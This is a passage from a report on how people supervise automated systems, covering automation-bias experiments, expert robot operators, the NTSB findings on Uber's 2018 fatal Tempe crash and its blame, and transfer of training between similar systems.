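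The statistical analysis also appears to treat runs by the same person as independent. Twenty-seven people intervened once in each of four tunnels, giving 108 interventions. Jiang and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them. They report 96 residual degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of scatter. This equals 108 minus the 12 combinations of group and tunnel, as it would if a different person had produced every run. But a cautious person is probably cautious in all four tunnels, so a test of expertise should rest on differences between people. With 27 people in three groups, that test has 24 degrees of freedom.

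The size of the problem depends on how similar each person's four results are. The test statistic F should shrink to roughly

F / (1 + 3ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one person's results in any two tunnels. With 24 degrees of freedom, F has to exceed 3.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For timing, the reported F is 5.35, so the difference between groups would no longer be significant if ρ were above about 0.19, which is a modest correlation. For the waypoints, F is 3.40, and any positive correlation would push it below the threshold.

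The results for area are even less reliable. The degrees of freedom imply a single robot-only run per tunnel, so the comparison is between 44 novice runs and four robot-only runs. Failing to find a difference with so few runs is weak evidence that novices add nothing. The paper also reports p-values below 0.001 for the advantage of the more skilled groups over novices and over the robot, but the overall test of group differences gave p = 0.036. Given that result, the pairwise test used in the paper could not produce a p-value below about 0.02. The F value for the confidence ratings is also wrong, since the printed means and spreads give about 9 instead of the reported 23.3, although 9 would still be significant.

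The finding that novices act sooner is plausible but needs replication, and the ranking of groups by area explored is tentative. As of late 2026, no one appears to have replicated the experiment. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of robot learning in which eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers compared each correction with what the robot was about to do, using a reference estimate of how well the task would go after either action. The human action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections, even though the robot was still learning and there was plenty to correct.

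### Two experts and a team of real robots

The simulator reproduces robots that a CSIRO-led team entered in the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA. Robots in the competition search tunnels and caves for hidden objects. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) compared how the real robots performed with and without expert operators.

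Four of the 16 missions were hour-long cave runs, analysed afterwards, in which operators drove the robots by hand for less than 4% of the time. The other 12 were controlled half-hour runs at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. Two operators took part, each with about 100 hours of experience in such missions. On each course, an operator first led a team of three or four robots in a search for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. The operator then watched the robots search the same course on their own and could only confirm or reject the objects they reported.

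The teams found 90 of 96 objects with an operator in charge. The robots alone found 81, though that total seems to include two they located just after time ran out. Most of the gap came from one pair of runs, in which the operator's team found 14 objects and the robots alone found seven. A new obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the robots could not reach the area beyond it without help. In the other five pairs, the operators' teams found 76 objects and the robots alone found 74. The operators' teams also covered about 11% more ground. They had two safety incidents and the robots alone had three, too few to support the 34% reduction in the incident rate that the researchers report.

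The expert operators mattered a great deal in one situation and very little in the rest. This is roughly what one hopes for from supervision, but an average over many missions can therefore hide most of its value. The fixed order of the runs also complicates the comparison. The robots always worked alone second, after any wear from the first run and with an operator who had already seen where objects might be.

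The interviews are at least as informative as the scores. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said that they had underestimated them and would step in less often. One concluded that it was best to "leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The same operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators took over because they distrusted the automation, then damaged robots by rolling them over. The other admitted that he wanted to intervene more on a day when he was in a bad mood.

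Even operators with 100 hours of experience still had to learn when the robots could recover unaided. An operator who always steps in when a robot hesitates never finds out whether it would have recovered, and so can gain experience while continuing to intervene needlessly. One of the two operators recommended that newcomers begin by watching the robots work unaided. That advice is sensible, but it rests on one person's impressions, and Robinson and colleagues did not test whether watching improved anyone's later interventions.

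### Controlling a system and watching it

An older experiment suggests that there are limits to what people can learn by watching a system. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, asked whether people learn to detect faults better by controlling a system or by monitoring it. Their earlier report, *The Internal Model*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

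Eighteen students either used a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Several times in each trial, the way the cursor responded changed. Normally the stick mostly set its speed. After the change, the stick mostly set its acceleration, which made the cursor harder to keep steady. The students had to pull a trigger as soon as they noticed. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three. A second group did the same in the opposite order, and a third monitored for all six days. The score combined accuracy and speed:

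score = 10 × A − t,

where t is the average response time in seconds and A is a measure of accuracy from signal detection theory that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

Those who controlled the cursor detected changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored it. This is not surprising, since they could feel their hand working differently and could test a suspicion by moving the stick. When they switched to monitoring, they did better than people who were monitoring for the first time, even though they now had only the screen to go by. The third group gained nothing measurable from its first three days of monitoring. Monitoring also did not prepare people to detect faults while controlling, apart from a small advantage on the first day of testing that disappeared on the second.

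Kessel and Wickens concluded that monitors with manual experience rely on different perceptual cues than monitors without it. Controlling the system seems to have taught people what to look for. The third group had seen dozens of changes a day, with feedback after every trial, so its lack of progress was not due to seeing too few failures.

However, each group had only six people, and the fault was always of the same kind. Many modern supervisors also have no manual version of their task to practise. Nobody can guide a Patriot interceptor by hand, and the closest equivalent may be working through engagements in semi-automatic mode. The experiment is stronger evidence for having future supervisors of robots and cars drive them first.

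### Experience of an aid that fails

An operator who can see well may still not check what the machine reports. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm sounded and an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. The operator could accept the diagnosis or first open the relevant tank levels, flow rates and graphs to check it. Before the experiment, the instructors warned all participants that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses.

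In the first of two experiments, 56 engineering students worked in four groups. One group diagnosed every fault unaided. The second group had an aid that supplied only a diagnosis, the third group's aid also listed the steps to take, and the fourth group's aid carried out those steps once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

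Of the 18 students who missed the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed, so a failure to check does not explain their mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking without seeing, and it resembles the test-track crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the obstacle. Rules that require operators to check a display would not reliably prevent it.

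The second experiment tested whether having seen the aid fail makes a difference. Eighty-eight students used the most automated version. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. After that, the aid was correct either five or 20 times in a row before the critical wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the critical error | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
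| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure cut the error rate by about three quarters, but there were so few errors that the evidence is less solid than the percentages suggest. The published test gives a p-value below 0.03, and an exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.049. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference, so there is no sign here that seeing four times as many made people better or worse at catching the error.

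The early failure also changed what people did throughout the session. In the two groups that worked longest, students who had seen it opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking afterwards. This is close to the ideal of calibrated trust, since they could value the aid while still checking its diagnoses. The lasting effect also fits the observation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour.

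The effect occurred within a single session of at most two hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that complacency in real work develops over months and years, and their experiment does not show how long one bad diagnosis would keep a professional operator careful.

### Which failures, and how many

The evidence for training people on a generally unreliable system is much weaker than the evidence that experience of failure helps. In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on automation that was either always right or right half the time. They then worked for two and a half hours with automation that was either fully reliable or 60% reliable. Their training had no strong effect on performance or complacency. The reliability of the automation they used after training mattered more. The less reliable automation lowered their performance and self-confidence, while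 the fully reliable automation made them complacent.

This does not quite contradict the life-support experiment. People trained on automation that is wrong half the time learn to expect a bad machine, but they can discover within minutes that the next one is better or worse. People who see one surprising error from an otherwise good aid learn that a good aid can be wrong, which remains true however well it performs afterwards. The 40 participants could also choose among six levels of automation, and most settled on one that did much of the work but left the decisions to them, which may have protected them regardless of their training.

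The kind of failure also matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained students on an earlier version of the life-support simulation. For some, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm during training, while the others were only told that it could. When the aid first missed a fault in the later test, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. By the second missed fault, the warned group had caught up, with 22% overlooking it. They had learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training, but on a real spacecraft that failure might have done serious harm.

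When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students followed it. Those who had experienced missed alarms were just as likely to do so. They had learned to doubt the alarm but still trusted the diagnosis. In a later experiment, 45 people each trained on a similar system that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them. A week later, those who had trained with missed faults were again very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

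Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, because operators who distrust only the faulty function can keep using the sound ones. But it also means that training needs to include staged failures of every important function. For example, a Patriot crew that had learned to suspect ghost tracks might still have believed a wrong label on a real track.

### What kind of experience helps

Experience with a task only partly protects supervisors from accepting a system's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%. Even the most experienced readers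 were new to this system and had seen it be right ten times in a row.

Operators seem to benefit most from doing the task by hand, where that is possible, and from catching the particular machine making its characteristic errors. Both teach them what to look for. Watching a machine succeed for hours helps much less, with one exception, which Robinson and colleagues' operators noticed. People who have seen a robot free itself from a corner have a reason to wait the next time, and the novices in the tunnel study had no such reason.

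A trainee who sees only failures may simply become quicker to intervene, and one who sees only recoveries may become slower. Trainees need to see both to learn to tell faults from harmless quirks. None of these experiments trained people on a deliberate mixture and then counted both needless interventions and missed faults. The life-support studies come closest to showing better discrimination, because their students could look up the readings that would settle whether the aid was right. More checking improves judgment when such readings are available, but a missile crew with only seconds to decide may have no time to check.

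These results support Hawley's call for training on hard cases, as long as the machine is right in some of them. The Army knew before 2003 that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, for example, so it could have shown crews that failure in a simulator. But such training seems to give little protection against failures it leaves out, and instructors can stage only the failures they know about.

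## The test-car operator in Tempe, 2018

Uber's self-driving division trained its test-car operators to look out for jaywalkers by sending motorised dummies across the road on a closed course. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of the company's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the training, knew the route and had a working brake pedal, but she was looking down.

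The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning legal fault. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental software, which did all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance. The operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

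### What the car detected and withheld

The car's radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
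| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Switched between these two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found it partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
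| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found it fully in the car's path and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the pause, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which were the evidence that it was moving across the road. The software also assigned vehicles and bicycles a likely goal of following their lane, but assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the pedestrian's movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

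Uber had added the one-second pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

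The pause probably mattered less than the misclassification before it. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking within those limits from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph only to the low or mid-30s. That might have improved Herzberg's chances, but the misclassification had already delayed braking by more than four seconds.

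The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off when it was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British research centre's track test, the standard car also either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly. Without that backup, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, and the car did not alert her to one until a fifth of a second before impact.

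### A trained operator on a familiar route

Vasquez had worked for Uber since June 2017. The training lasted at least three weeks, starting with company policy and manual driving, then covering closed-course training, emergency decisions and the software's limitations. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test before a mentor supervised them on public roads. After completing the programme, Vasquez drove the 11.2-mile loop in autonomous mode 73 times. She had no disciplinary record and had been rewarded for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB concluded that neither her driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash.

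That conclusion is a little broader than the evidence for it. The NTSB describes the lesson on limitations only in general terms, so it is unclear whether operators knew that the software did not account for jaywalking pedestrians or that it could hold back both the brakes and the alarm. Knowing this might have made an operator more careful. But Vasquez did not need that knowledge to recognise a person in the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

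Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Even a careful driver might have missed her at first, because the car was coming out of a curve. But from 3.9 seconds before impact, she was in the area a driver normally scans on a straight road, under street lighting and with nothing blocking the view.

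The inward-facing camera showed that Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her last look down began about six seconds before the impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. Her phone was out of the camera's view, but the streaming service's records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

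About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, so she was not too absorbed to respond to an alarm. But the crash alarm sounded far less than three seconds before impact, and Uber's safety plan relied on operators to notice hazards without an alarm.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez began her training under the old arrangement and switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

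The second operator could notice things the first missed and, in the NTSB's view, reminded the first of what the job was. A colleague's presence also made it harder to watch a programme on duty. Uber had cameras that could have partly replaced this informal supervision, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher, so Uber had reason to suspect a wider problem before the crash.

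### How trouble-free miles lower attention

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Someone driving an ordinary car who looks away for half a minute will probably drift out of the lane or hit something. In an automated car, usually nothing happens, so the driver doesn't get the feedback that normally discourages inattention. On her first lap that night, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg, and the car drove on without trouble.

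Repeated success is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose that none of Vasquez's 73 laps had involved a dangerous failure. If each lap carries an independent probability p of such a failure, the probability of 73 clean laps is

(1 − p)⁷³,

which is still about 5% when p is 4%. A perfect record would therefore leave open a failure rate as high as one lap in 25. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If the fatal combination of errors occurred once in that many trips, an operator with 73 laps had only about one chance in 700 of having met it. Experience on the route would have taught her the car's common quirks very well while telling her almost nothing about its rarest failures.

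Studies of attention mostly link greater trust in automation to less monitoring, though not all do. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on cars, aircraft, ships and trains. It cites an analysis of California test-car records in which drivers' reaction times rose with the distance travelled. The researchers who did the analysis took this as a sign of growing trust. Flight simulator studies also linked high trust among pilots to less monitoring. But in one road study trust did not predict how often people looked at possible hazards, and in a ship simulator the most trusting cadet was the quickest to recognise that the autopilot had failed. The California result is also only a correlation, and reaction times might have lengthened because later takeovers were less urgent.

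The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, but it also described one of her long looks away as deliberate. She appears to have set up a phone before the drive, which would be a choice rather than a lapse of attention late in a dull shift. Complacency may explain why that choice felt safe, but it explains less convincingly why she broke a rule for which Uber dismissed people.

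More knowledge of the car would probably not have kept the operator's eyes on the road. Hawley's doubts about vigilance among Patriot crews apply better here than to the Patriot shootdowns, where the known errors were misunderstandings. The Tempe operator needed something to break up long, uneventful driving, such as a partner, regular checks of the camera or an alarm when she looked away for too long.

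### Who answered for the death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations acted as safety manager without safety experience. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light oversight of testing as contributing factors.

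The local county attorney had worked with Uber before and passed the criminal case to a neighbouring county. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain its reasons. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its Arizona tests, according to Meyer (2019). In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit.

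That same year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). The judge accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her conduct against her employer's.

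In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) had already used the crash to warn of this kind of outcome. The title borrows the term for the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputations of the technology and those who built it. Elish sees the pattern in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the control room gave operators misleading information and the press then blamed human error. The reprimand an Army board recommended for a Patriot officer looks similar.

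Elish thinks such blame is most likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the operator is visible. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had found the manufacturer at fault by the time the public heard about the overdoses. Within days of the crash in Tempe, television stations were replaying footage of the operator looking down, and the police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault.

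Elish was right about who would face charges, but the concept fits Vasquez imperfectly. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the car's screen or at her phone. A Patriot crew with ten seconds and a false label had very little control over the outcome, whereas Vasquez had a clear view, a brake and enough time, and would probably have prevented the death by doing her job. At least some of the blame placed on her was therefore deserved. The stronger objection is that only she was criminally charged, although Uber's managers had removed her partner, watched few of the recordings and relied on a kind of vigilance that people are known to be bad at.

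### Testing the tracing condition

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, published 18 days before the crash, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to ask who was in control without starting from who was nearest. One of the paper's two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, the tracking condition, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The car clearly failed to do this, because it did not expect people to cross mid-block.

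Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea comes from philosophical work on responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving several people. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use. The commanders in their example accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody meets the condition, because it requires the same person to understand the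 weapon and accept responsibility for its use.

Vasquez comes close to meeting both parts. She had studied the software and watched it for months, and she knew that her job was to prevent collisions. But she may not have known how the car would behave in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. An operator could hardly discover a silent one-second pause by driving the route, so Vasquez could not have understood that part of the system unless Uber explained it.

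Uber's engineers knew about the pause because they had built it. It is less clear whether they felt responsible for its effects. Their design assigned emergencies to the operator, which could have led them to see a failure to brake as the operator's responsibility. This resembles the division of responsibility between programmers and commanders, with the operator in the commander's role.

The managers may be the best candidates for responsibility. They could have asked the engineers about the pause and watched recordings of the operators, and they had no good reason to think that others would not hold them responsible for a death. By the same reasoning that traces a drunk driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink, theirs also traces back to the decision to put one person in the car without adequate supervision. They had apparently not thought the risk through, but that is no defence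 if they were in a position to do so.

On a lenient reading, at least one person satisfied the condition, and probably several did, but nobody may have satisfied it if it requires actually having both kinds of understanding. Because the condition's wording is "in the position to understand", an organisation could claim that its system was under human control simply because someone could have read the manual.

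The larger difficulty is that understanding a system does not make an operator pay attention to it. Even if Uber had explained every detail of the software and Vasquez had accepted full responsibility for it, she could still have looked down for those five seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly anticipate this when they say that designing for the condition means finding out whether people are "in practice able and motivated" to do their part. This requirement is more demanding than the formal definition, and it is the part Uber most clearly neglected. Tracing also helps with the question of blame, because it allows both an operator and her managers to be responsible for the same death.

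### Safety drivers and remote assistants since the crash

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car and made the one in the driver's seat responsible only for the road. A new camera sounded a chime if that person looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited shifts in the driver's seat to four hours, with a break after two. New operators had at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, covering distraction, communication between the two operators, and the software's limits. Uber also removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and held the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

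Most of these measures shorten the time the operator spends watching, make lapses visible or give the operator help when attention fails. They do not depend on the operator knowing the car better. The NTSB said that the changes began to address the problems, but it did not measure whether operators became more attentive. Because Uber changed so much at once, a better safety record would not have shown which change was responsible.

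Companies have since moved the supervisor further from the controls. When Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat, away from the pedals. Other driverless cars have no supervisor on board and rely on remote assistants, who see the car's camera images and send guidance when the car's software cannot determine how to proceed. Waymo's safety chief told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company's remote assistants give guidance but do not drive the cars, and that some of the assistants work in the Philippines.

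Remote assistance avoids much of the boredom of the Tempe job because people handle a series of requests instead of watching one car for hours. But the car, like a robot that asks for help, must first detect the problem. Uber's software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a remote assistant to assess the scene and respond. Remote assistants can help with a blocked lane or confusing roadworks, but they cannot replace a safety driver while software still makes high-confidence errors about people in the road.

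Remote assistants' experience is also skewed, but differently from a safety driver's. Vasquez mostly saw laps that the car handled, while a remote assistant mostly sees moments when the car is stuck and has detected that it is. Neither job offers much practice with a car that makes an error without signaling it, so training would have to provide that practice.

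## How far skill carries over between similar systems

A safety driver or a missile crew becomes familiar with one particular machine. Eventually the operator moves to a newer model, or the manufacturer changes the old one. Some of what the operator learned will still apply, and some will be wrong.

### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer from system A to system B, researchers train one group on B from the start and another on A first. They then compare how long each group needs on B to reach the same standard. If C is the time that the unprepared group needs and E is the time that the prepared group needs,

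percentage transfer = 100 × (C − E) / C.

Suppose that learners need 20 hours on B without preparation, but only 12 after 10 hours on A. The saving is eight hours, or 40%, so each hour on A saves 0.8 hours on B. The prepared group still trains for 22 hours in total, so starting on A is worthwhile only if an hour on A costs less than 80% of the price of an hour on B, or is safer. Both are often true when A is a desktop simulator and B is an aircraft. If the prepared group instead needs 22 hours on B, transfer is −10%, and each hour on A adds 0.2 hours to the training needed on B.

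Each extra hour on A usually saves less time on B than the hour before. If a further 10 hours on A cut the time needed on B only from 12 hours to 11, the average saving over all 20 hours would be 0.45 hours per hour on A, but the last 10 would have saved only 0.1 hours each. Transfer can also differ by direction. In Kessel and Wickens's cursor experiment, skill carried over much better from controlling to watching than the reverse.

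An average can hide poor transfer on the action that matters most. Suppose 19 of the 20 hours of training on B cover routine work and one covers an emergency stop, whose lever moves the opposite way from the one on A. After training on A, learners need only 10 hours for the routine work, but they need two for the stop because they have to unlearn the old movement. The total is still 12 hours and the saving is still 40%, but transfer for the stop alone is −100%. A school that applied the average saving to every part of the course would allow 36 minutes for the stop, which takes two hours to learn.

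The time a learner needs to reach a standard is also a poor measure of how well they do on the first attempt. A learner may adjust to a lever that works in reverse after a few tries, which adds little to the total training time. In an emergency, an operator may get only one try, perhaps months after the course.

### Systems that look alike

In an early theory of transfer, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that skill carries over to the extent that two tasks share elements. An element can be a control, a procedure or an idea about how the system works. But a shared element can also mislead operators if it prompts an action that doesn't fit the new system.

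*Nuclear Control Room Modifications and the Role of Transfer of Training Principles* (Sawyer, Pain and colleagues, 1982) reviewed the evidence for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission while power plants were modifying their control rooms. Its principles separate what operators see from what they have to do.

| | The old action is still right | The old action is now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The new system looks the same | Skill carries over | Habit causes errors |
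| The new system looks different | Skill usually still carries over | Habit causes fewer errors, because less prompts it |

Designers can therefore change a display fairly safely if the operator's response stays the same. If the response has to change, changing the display too may warn the operator that the old habit no longer applies. Upgrades are dangerous when they keep the familiar panel but change what a control does. Patriot's firing modes come close to this, since the crew sits at the same console in both modes but doing nothing has opposite effects in each.

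Understanding why an action works also helps skill carry over. Sawyer and colleagues found that transfer was generally greatest when the old and new tasks were conceptually similar, even if they looked quite different. With enough practice, interference from the old task seemed to disappear. They also warned against treating every change as a risk, because an inconsistent control room may already be causing errors from this interference that a redesign can remove.

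Most of this evidence came from university laboratories. The reviewers found no research on transfer in modified control rooms and little on how stress affects transfer, even though a wrong habit would do the most harm in an emergency, when operators are under stress.

In *Interface changes causing accidents*, Besnard and Cacitti (2005) studied the death of a steelworks operator at a machine whose controls were arranged differently from those the operator was used to. They combined their analysis of the accident with an experiment on negative transfer. The experiment is useful because an accident alone cannot establish that habit was to blame, since a hurried newcomer might also press the wrong button. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, count this work among the studies that link negative transfer to tasks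 that look alike but differ in structure.

Pennings and colleagues also point out that convincing demonstrations of negative transfer are rare, and they found only about a dozen recent studies of it. This is a reason to doubt that moving between similar systems is generally harmful. But the rarity may partly reflect how researchers measure transfer, since averaging over a whole task can hide one bad habit, and practice soon removes the habit. An older review that Pennings and colleagues cite concluded that transfer between very similar tasks is mostly positive, but that the exceptions can be serious when they involve crucial elements.

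### Dutch naval operators in a new simulator

Around 2000, the Royal Netherlands Navy trained its radar operators on a generic simulator before moving them to one that copied the operations room of a particular class of frigate. The generic simulator had the same functions but a simpler screen and, in some cases, different procedures. The frigate simulators were expensive and had few places, so the navy planned to rely more on generic ones. But instructors had noticed that students' performance dropped when they switched.

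In *Optimizing the Transfer Between Generic and Type-Specific Simulators*, Bots and Schaafstal measured the drop in performance by giving students the same exercise three times. Each student had to track and identify four radar contacts, report them by voice and coordinate with colleagues when one contact moved into another area. Before the second attempt, students had six one-hour lessons on the frigate simulator's controls. Experienced instructors counted each student's correct actions from video recordings.

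| Average correct actions | Generic simulator, end of training | Frigate simulator, start of training | Frigate simulator, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks (out of 26) | 24.6 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
| Voice reports (out of 26) | 25.1 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| Special procedure (out of 15) | 13.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| Total (out of 67) | 63.2 | 28.9 | 48.7 |

Students lost more than half their score and had recovered only part of it by the end of the course. Their voice reports also got worse, although the content barely depended on the equipment. Searching an unfamiliar screen may have left them little attention for talking. Some students coped far better than others, and the standard deviation of total scores rose from 2.8 to 13.3.

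A drop in score on moving to a new system is not necessarily negative transfer. To show negative transfer, the navy would have needed a group that went straight to the frigate simulator, and those students might have scored even lower than 28.9. The students also spent almost two weeks on other material between the simulators, so they may have forgotten some of what they had learned. No group retook the exercise on the generic simulator after the same delay, and the school would not allow such a control group. The analysis included only 21 of the 34 students who started, because others fell ill or dropped out.

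Near-perfect scores on a generic simulator did not mean that a student was ready for the real one. The timetable probably made the problem worse, since students practised for 56 hours on the easier simulator and only 18 to 24 on the harder one.

Bots and Schaafstal also criticised the teaching as "button-oriented". Instructors concentrated on how the controls differed, and students struggled to see that the two simulators did the same job. Bots and Schaafstal recommended teaching the common functions first. One expert interviewed by Pennings and colleagues instead stressed thorough training in differences, at least where two aircraft have similar emergency procedures. Instructors could follow both recommendations by first explaining what the systems share and then drilling the few actions for which the old response is wrong, although neither study tested this combination. Aviation has a formal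 system for rating such differences between aircraft.

### Habits that training creates

Pennings and colleagues interviewed ten experienced instructors and training developers, seven from commercial aviation and one each from military aviation, shipping and medicine. Most of their examples concern the move from training to real work, but the mechanism is the same when an operator switches between two machines. A trainee learns a response that works in one setting and repeats it in another where it doesn't.

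The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in November 2001 illustrates the danger. Shortly after take-off from New York, the Airbus A300 met turbulence from the aircraft ahead. The pilot pushed the rudder hard in both directions, which overstressed the tail until part of it broke off. US investigators concluded that an unrealistic simulator exercise might have taught pilots to respond to such turbulence too aggressively. They also listed the aircraft's sensitive rudder design as a factor.

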